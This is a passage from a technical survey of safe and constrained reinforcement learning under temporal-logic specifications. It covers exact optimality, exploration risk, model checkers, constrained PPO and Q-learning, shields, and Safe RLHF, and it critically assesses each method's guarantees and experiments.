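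If $\zeta=0$, only the safest policies meet the threshold, and no finite number of samples guarantees that the agent finds one exactly. In many applications, an operator can avoid this problem by choosing a slightly higher threshold and accepting the relaxed guarantee. For example, a threshold of 0.92 with $\varepsilon=0.02$ ensures a constraint probability of at least 0.9. However, the success guarantee then refers to the best policy for 0.92, which may succeed less often than the best policy for 0.9.

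### Exactly optimal policies and regret

For a single reachability objective, *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that guarantees more than convergence. With probability one, every policy it returns from some stage on is exactly optimal. The algorithm needs neither a generative model nor knowledge of the smallest transition probability.

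In stage $k$, the algorithm guesses that every possible transition has a probability of at least $2^{-k}$, and it aims for an error and a failure probability of $2^{-k}$ as well. It simulates runs, collapses the end components it has found and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the target from each state. The guess is correct once $k is large enough. Because there are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, there is a gap between the value of an optimal policy and that of the next best. Once the permitted error is below this gap, every near-optimal policy that the algorithm can return is optimal.

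The gap can be extremely small. For 10 states, 2 actions and transition probabilities in tenths, the general lower bound that Palasamudram and colleagues prove is about $10^{-58}$, which would put the guaranteed stage at about 193. Each stage can also need an enormous number of simulations, because a run may need a long sequence of unlikely moves to reach a rare transition. In practice the algorithm did much better. On nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each, the policy's success settled at a median stage of 2. On one of them, a model of philosophers competing for forks, the bounds on the value began to converge only around stage 16, so the agent had a good policy long before it could have shown that the policy was good.

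Exact optimality in finite time does not generally extend to risk thresholds, because the right amount of randomisation usually depends on the exact transition probabilities. Suppose the agent in the earlier example can wait safely or leave, and leaving leads to the hazard with an unknown probability $h$. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent should leave in a fraction $0.1/h$ of runs. If $h=0.5$ but the agent estimates it as 0.49, it leaves in 20.4% of runs instead of 20% and enters the hazard in 10.2%, above the 10% allowed. Better estimates reduce this error, but the agent cannot remove it completely because there is no gap between policies.

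A regret bound instead limits the total loss over all rounds of learning. Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm for LTL specifications whose average regret per round tends to zero. They also need a lower bound on the transition probabilities to learn which transitions are possible. As Palasamudram and colleagues point out, such a guarantee still allows the agent to use a suboptimal policy in infinitely many rounds. For example, an agent could use a bad policy in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on indefinitely, which amounts to only 20 of the first million rounds. For a specification with a constraint, a regret bound on success would need a companion bound on the violations.

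### Behaviour while learning

The November convergence theorem and the revision's sample bounds limit how often the learned policy violates the constraint, but not how often the agent violates it while collecting samples. In the November version the agent explores at random, and in the revision it samples every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. This is harmless in a simulator. In the real world, the robot whose trips end in a trap one time in ten would fall into the trap about 152 times while collecting 1,520 samples of the action *go*.

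Restarts have the same limitation. An agent that can restart after entering an absorbing trap does not treat the trap as irreversible during training, although it is irreversible under the specification. The optimism in the algorithm of Perez and colleagues makes this worse, because it sends the agent towards the actions with the most uncertain outcomes and assumes that they succeed. An engineer training on a physical system therefore needs a separate method for safe exploration and prior knowledge of some actions that are safe to try.

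## Experiments on larger problems and with neural-network policies

Both versions of the paper by Wagner and colleagues are purely theoretical, so evidence about larger problems must come from related methods. When the transition probabilities are known, model checkers can handle constrained problems with millions of states. For robots and simulated cars, whose positions and speeds vary continuously, researchers train neural networks instead, and most of the guarantees from the previous sections no longer apply.

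### Many small planning problems instead of one linear program

A linear program for planning typically has a variable for each state-action pair, so the solver runs out of memory on large models. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, avoid this by solving a series of ordinary planning problems, each maximising a weighted sum of the objectives.

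In an example with two targets, one action reaches the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6, while another reaches them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The task is to maximise the probability of reaching the first target while keeping that of the second at 0.7 or more. Maximising a weighted sum that favours the second target gives (0.1, 0.9), and counting only the first target gives (0.4, 0.6). Mixing the two gives 0.3 for the first target at the required 0.7 for the second. The algorithm then tries equal weights and finds that no policy's two probabilities add up to more than 1. The first probability therefore cannot exceed 0.3 when the second is at least 0.7, so the algorithm stops.

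In general, each round either finds a new point on the trade-off curve or proves that the current mix is optimal. The resulting mixture policy draws one of the policies found in these rounds. The number of rounds can be exponential, but the benchmarks needed only two to eight for a query with thresholds.

| Model | States | Linear program | Weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task scheduling, small | 31,965 | 59 s | 6.1 s |
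| Consensus protocol, medium | 61,017 | 144 s | 0.87 s |
| Consensus protocol, large | 181,129 | out of memory | 2.8 s |
| Team formation, large | 907,993 | out of memory | 5.7 s |
| Task scheduling, large | 2,457,510 | out of memory | 3,939 s |

These times come from a 2012 desktop computer with 8 GB of memory, so the absolute limits are out of date. Approximating the whole trade-off curve took about 90 minutes for the largest scheduling model. Adding a third objective to the large team-formation model raised the number of points on the curve from 6 to 57 and the time from 13 to 142 seconds.

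The faster method is less accurate. Forejt and colleagues use value iteration, which stops when its estimates change by less than a set amount, here $10^{-6}$. The estimates can still be off by much more than that. For example, if an agent can retry forever and each attempt reaches the target with probability $10^{-7}$, the true probability of reaching it is 1. But the estimate rises by only $10^{-7}$ per round, so the iteration can stop near zero.

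PRISM, the model checker in which Forejt and colleagues implemented their method, can still check whether several thresholds are achievable together, optimise one objective under thresholds on the others, or approximate the trade-off curve. Storm, a newer model checker, also uses weighted sums and extends them to long-run average rewards and to models in which events take a random amount of time. It can also restrict the search to policies that do not randomise, which is a harder problem and requires integer variables. Both tools need a complete model, including its transition probabilities.

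### Violations as costs

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds temporal rules to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. An automaton monitors each rule and assigns a cost when the agent breaks it. A rule that requires the agent to reach something keeps adding cost until the agent does so. The designer chooses a weight for each rule and a limit on the discounted cost, and a primal-dual method adjusts the penalty for violations during training.

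The main test uses CARLA, a driving simulator, with 100,000 training steps and three random seeds. The table lists averages and standard deviations for two versions of the method, with cost limits of 0.02 (strict) and 0.1 (loose).

| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 |
| PPO with ordinary cost constraints | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 |
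| PPO with temporal rules, strict | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
| PPO with temporal rules, loose | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |
| Collision costs only, loose limit | 0.193 ± 0.081 | 0.269 ± 0.297 |

The strict version reduces the collision rate by 45% compared with plain PPO, but with three seeds this difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. The variant in the last row, from the paper's ablation study, has no temporal rules. It still performs about as well on average as the loose version, although its share of the route completed varies much more between seeds. The experiment therefore does not establish that the temporal rules caused the improvement. The strict version's reported average cost is 0.25, far above its limit of 0.02.

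In a simpler task, a robot moves between coloured zones under rules such as "avoid blue until green". Plain PPO hit walls least often, at 3.7%, compared with 4.3% and 4.7% for two versions with temporal rules. Rewards were similar. Zhang and colleagues argue that plain PPO cannot enforce the temporal rules, but their table for this task does not show how often each method broke them.

Their theorem guarantees only that training approaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where small changes to the policy and the multiplier bring no further improvement. This is much weaker than convergence to an optimal policy. The bound on the neighbourhood's size includes a term that does not shrink with more training, even if the gradient estimates are exact. A stationary point may also violate the constraint, because the algorithm caps the multiplier and enforcing the constraint may require a higher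 value.

### A limit on the worst moment of a run

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, use the constraint to filter actions. For each state of the automaton, they identify the events that would make the specification impossible to satisfy. A safety score between −1 and 1 measures how far the robot is from such an event, and it is negative when one occurs. If $c_t$ is the score at step $t$, a neural network estimates

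$$Q^c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{t\ge 0} c_t\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big],$$

the expected worst score over the rest of the run. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those with $Q^c(s,a)>0$. Because the score depends on the automaton's state, the constraint can change during a run. For example, a robot may have to avoid an area only until it reaches its first goal.

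A second technique helps the agent learn from failed attempts. When the robot misses its subgoal, the algorithm relabels the attempt as if the place the robot reached had been the subgoal.

The tests use a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot with eight joints. Each is trained for five million steps with five seeds. One baseline learns a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step. The other uses a reward machine and ends a training run when the agent breaks a safety rule. The table shows the range of average success rates across the three robots.

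| Task | Constrained Q-learning | Separate policies with penalties | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 84–100% | 91–99% | 0–1% |
| One goal, avoiding an area | 85–100% | 0–15% | 3–4% |
| Avoid an area until the first goal, then reach a second | 60–98% | 0% | 0–3% |
| Alternate between two goals forever, avoiding an area | 63–83% | 0% | 0% |

The baseline with separate policies did about as well as the new method when there was no safety constraint, but both baselines almost always failed when there was one. Replacing the worst score with a discounted sum of costs reduced the new method's success rate on safety tasks from 75.4% to 4.6%.

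However, a positive expected worst score does not limit the probability of a violation. If safe runs keep a margin of 0.5 and unsafe runs cross the line by 0.1, the expected worst score is positive even when four runs in five are unsafe, since $0.2\times 0.5-0.8\times 0.1=0.02$. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the same weakness in margin-based rewards, where a policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin and otherwise fails narrowly can score higher than one that always succeeds narrowly. This problem does not arise if both the environment and the policy are deterministic, because each action then leads to only one possible future.

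Manganaris and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges for finite sets of states and actions, but the proof does not cover the neural networks in the experiments. The method also requires a deterministic automaton with only an "infinitely often" condition, which excludes specifications such as "from some moment on, never leave $c$".

### Rewarding progress towards the next visit

Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, give the specification strict priority. Among the policies most likely to satisfy it, the agent should maximise a separate reward. They replace the satisfaction probability with a reward for each acceptance by the automaton, which they discount by the number of acceptances so far instead of by time. With discount factor $\gamma$, a run that accepts $k$ times earns

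$$\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots+\gamma^k=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\gamma^k).$$

Apart from the constant factor, this equals the probability of reaching the added goal in the translation by Hahn and colleagues, so it has the same drawback for runs that accept many times and then stop.

A neural-network policy may never reach these rewards if the first acceptance takes a long sequence of correct actions. The method therefore also rewards partial progress. Suppose the agent must keep visiting red, green and yellow regions, and an episode ends after it has visited red and green. The algorithm lists the automaton's possible routes to acceptance and finds the one along which the agent got furthest. In this example, that route is "red, green, yellow", and the agent earns 1/3 for each of its two completed steps.

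In all three test environments, the agent has to keep returning to several places, and two of the environments also have obstacles to avoid. With the new method, the automaton accepted on average 2.0, 1.8 and 2.6 times per run. All baselines that also optimised the separate reward scored zero. The one that rewarded only acceptances ignored the specification, while two that rewarded coming close to satisfying it learned to raise that reward without completing the task. A baseline trained on the specification alone averaged 0.8, 0.0 and 0.6. These figures show that the agent can complete its round more than once, but they don't measure the probability of satisfying the specification.

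The agent maximises the separate reward plus a weight $\lambda$ times the reward for acceptances, and the designer tunes $\lambda$ by hand. In one environment, weights of 100 and 200 gave no acceptances and separate rewards of 63 and 70. A weight of 300 gave 2.0 acceptances and a separate reward of 37, and a weight of 400 changed little. As in the earlier examples of weighted sums, the agent switches abruptly from one kind of policy to another as the weight increases.

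Shah and colleagues prove that a large enough weight gives the specification priority, provided that every policy that falls short of the best value for the specification does so by at least some fixed gap. With separate rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a gap of 0.01, the weight must exceed 10,000. But if policies may randomise, there is usually no such gap, because a policy that makes a mistake with tiny probability achieves almost the best value.

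### What gets lost between a table and a network

The exact methods from the previous sections require a list of states. For the eight-jointed robot, a coarse grid with ten values for each joint angle has $10^8$ cells, even without the robot's position and speed. A linear program with a variable for each cell and action would be too large to solve.

End components are even harder to replace. Finding them requires knowing which transitions are possible, while a network only generalises from the states it has seen to similar ones. If it misses a rare transition into a trap, the agent may treat a dangerous place as one where it can stay forever. The two quantities in the revision's sample bound are the smallest internal transition probability and the transient time, and neither has an obvious counterpart for a network.

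Discounting also brings back its bias towards early events. Kazemi and colleagues avoid it with average rewards, but their experiments use tables.

Training usually produces a single policy with no random draw at the start of each run, so it can miss optimal mixtures such as the one in the waiting example. A simple remedy would be to draw a random number at the start and give it to the network as an extra input, but none of the three methods does this.

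Success probabilities must also be estimated from trials. Manganaris and colleagues trained a policy for a robot arm in a storage cabinet and ran it on the real arm after it succeeded in all 16 simulated trials. But a policy with a true success probability of 0.83 would succeed in 16 straight trials about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is at least 0.9 takes 29 trials without a failure, and showing that it is at least 0.99 takes 299.

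Without further assumptions, no number of finite trials is enough to evaluate a specification on infinite runs. In the alternating task above, a trial counts as a success if the robot completes one loop within 1,000 steps without a violation. Some trials end with neither a success nor a violation. In one task in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), for example, an earlier method succeeded in 51% of trials and violated the specification in none, leaving 49% undecided.

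Checking the trained network directly would avoid this problem, but deep networks are hard to interpret, unreliable in unfamiliar situations and vulnerable to manipulated inputs (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*).

### Safety during training

A shield is a program that restricts the agent's actions during and after training. Most shields require a model of the dangers. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead build a shield from samples and guarantee that a safety formula holds with probability at least $q$.

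Their shield keeps a violation budget, which starts at $1-q$. At each step, the agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and decides how much budget to carry into each possible next state. The budget for each next state must be at least the unavoidable risk there, and the average budget after the step may not exceed the current budget.

In the waiting example with $q=0.9$, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. Leaving leads to the hazard half of the time. The hazard requires a budget of 1 and the target requires none, so leaving requires a budget of 0.5 on average. The agent can therefore leave with probability 0.2, which uses up the whole budget, since $0.2\times 0.5=0.1$. If it waits instead, it continues with a budget of zero and can never leave. This reproduces the optimal mixture without an initial draw, because the budget records that the agent has already had its chance to leave.

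When the probabilities are unknown, the shield estimates an interval for each and uses the worst-case value. If 50 of 100 attempts to leave end at the hazard, the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 0.40 to 0.60. The agent may then leave with a probability of at most $0.1/0.60$, or about 0.17. More data narrows the interval, which raises this limit without weakening the guarantee. With 5,000 hazards in 10,000 attempts, the limit is about 0.196.

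Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained PPO agents on two variants each of a media-streaming problem, a gridworld and the game Pacman. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair and set the overall confidence at 95%. Their shields met the required threshold whenever they could be built, but shields based on simple estimates often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes. In a slippery version of Pacman, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no shield could guarantee the threshold. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes per seed, with three seeds, so the theorem is stronger evidence of safety than the measured frequencies.

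The guarantee holds only if the designer knows which transitions are possible or has a lower bound on all positive transition probabilities. Otherwise, no amount of sampling can rule out an unseen danger. The designer also needs data on the dangerous actions before the shield exists, from earlier runs or, as in the experiments, from a simulator. The method covers only safety formulas, whose violations always show after finitely many steps, so it cannot enforce a requirement such as "return to the dock infinitely often".

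The guarantee of near-optimal reward is much weaker than the safety guarantee. One version depends on a bound on the time until a run settles, which is similar to the transient time. Without better information, the paper sets this bound to $n/m^{n}$, where $n$ is the number of product states and $m$ is the smallest transition probability. With 12 states and $m=0.1$, the bound is more than $10^{13}$ steps.

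This approach needs a finite model only for the part of the environment that matters for safety. The rest can be continuous, and a neural network can learn to maximise reward within the shield's limits. But a shield with a poor model can do harm. In the task with coloured zones, the shielded baseline of Zhang and colleagues hit walls at a rate of 12.0%, more than three times the rate for plain PPO.

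Zero-violation exploration instead starts from a policy the designer already knows is safe. The agent uses a new policy only as often as a pessimistic estimate of its risk allows. Suppose the known policy has a risk of 0.05, the limit is 0.1 and the new policy's risk could be as high as 0.3. The agent can then use the new policy in up to 20% of runs, since $0.8\times 0.05+0.2\times 0.3=0.1$. "Zero violation" means that, with high probability, the expected risk stays within the limit in every round of training, although individual runs can still be unsafe.

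### Language models with a separate cost constraint

Developers of language models use a related method to balance helpfulness against harm. Safe RLHF (2023) trains one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is, both from human comparisons. It then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit, adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training. A linear program over states would be impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ responses of ten tokens. Because the constraint applies to an average score, harmless answers to most prompts can offset harmful answers to a few. A successor, Rectified Policy Optimization, therefore penalises violations on each prompt separately. Another, HC-RLHF (2025), adds a statistical test that the trained model must pass before deployment. Both still depend on the learned harm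 score, which may be wrong, whereas an automaton checks exactly the condition the designer wrote.
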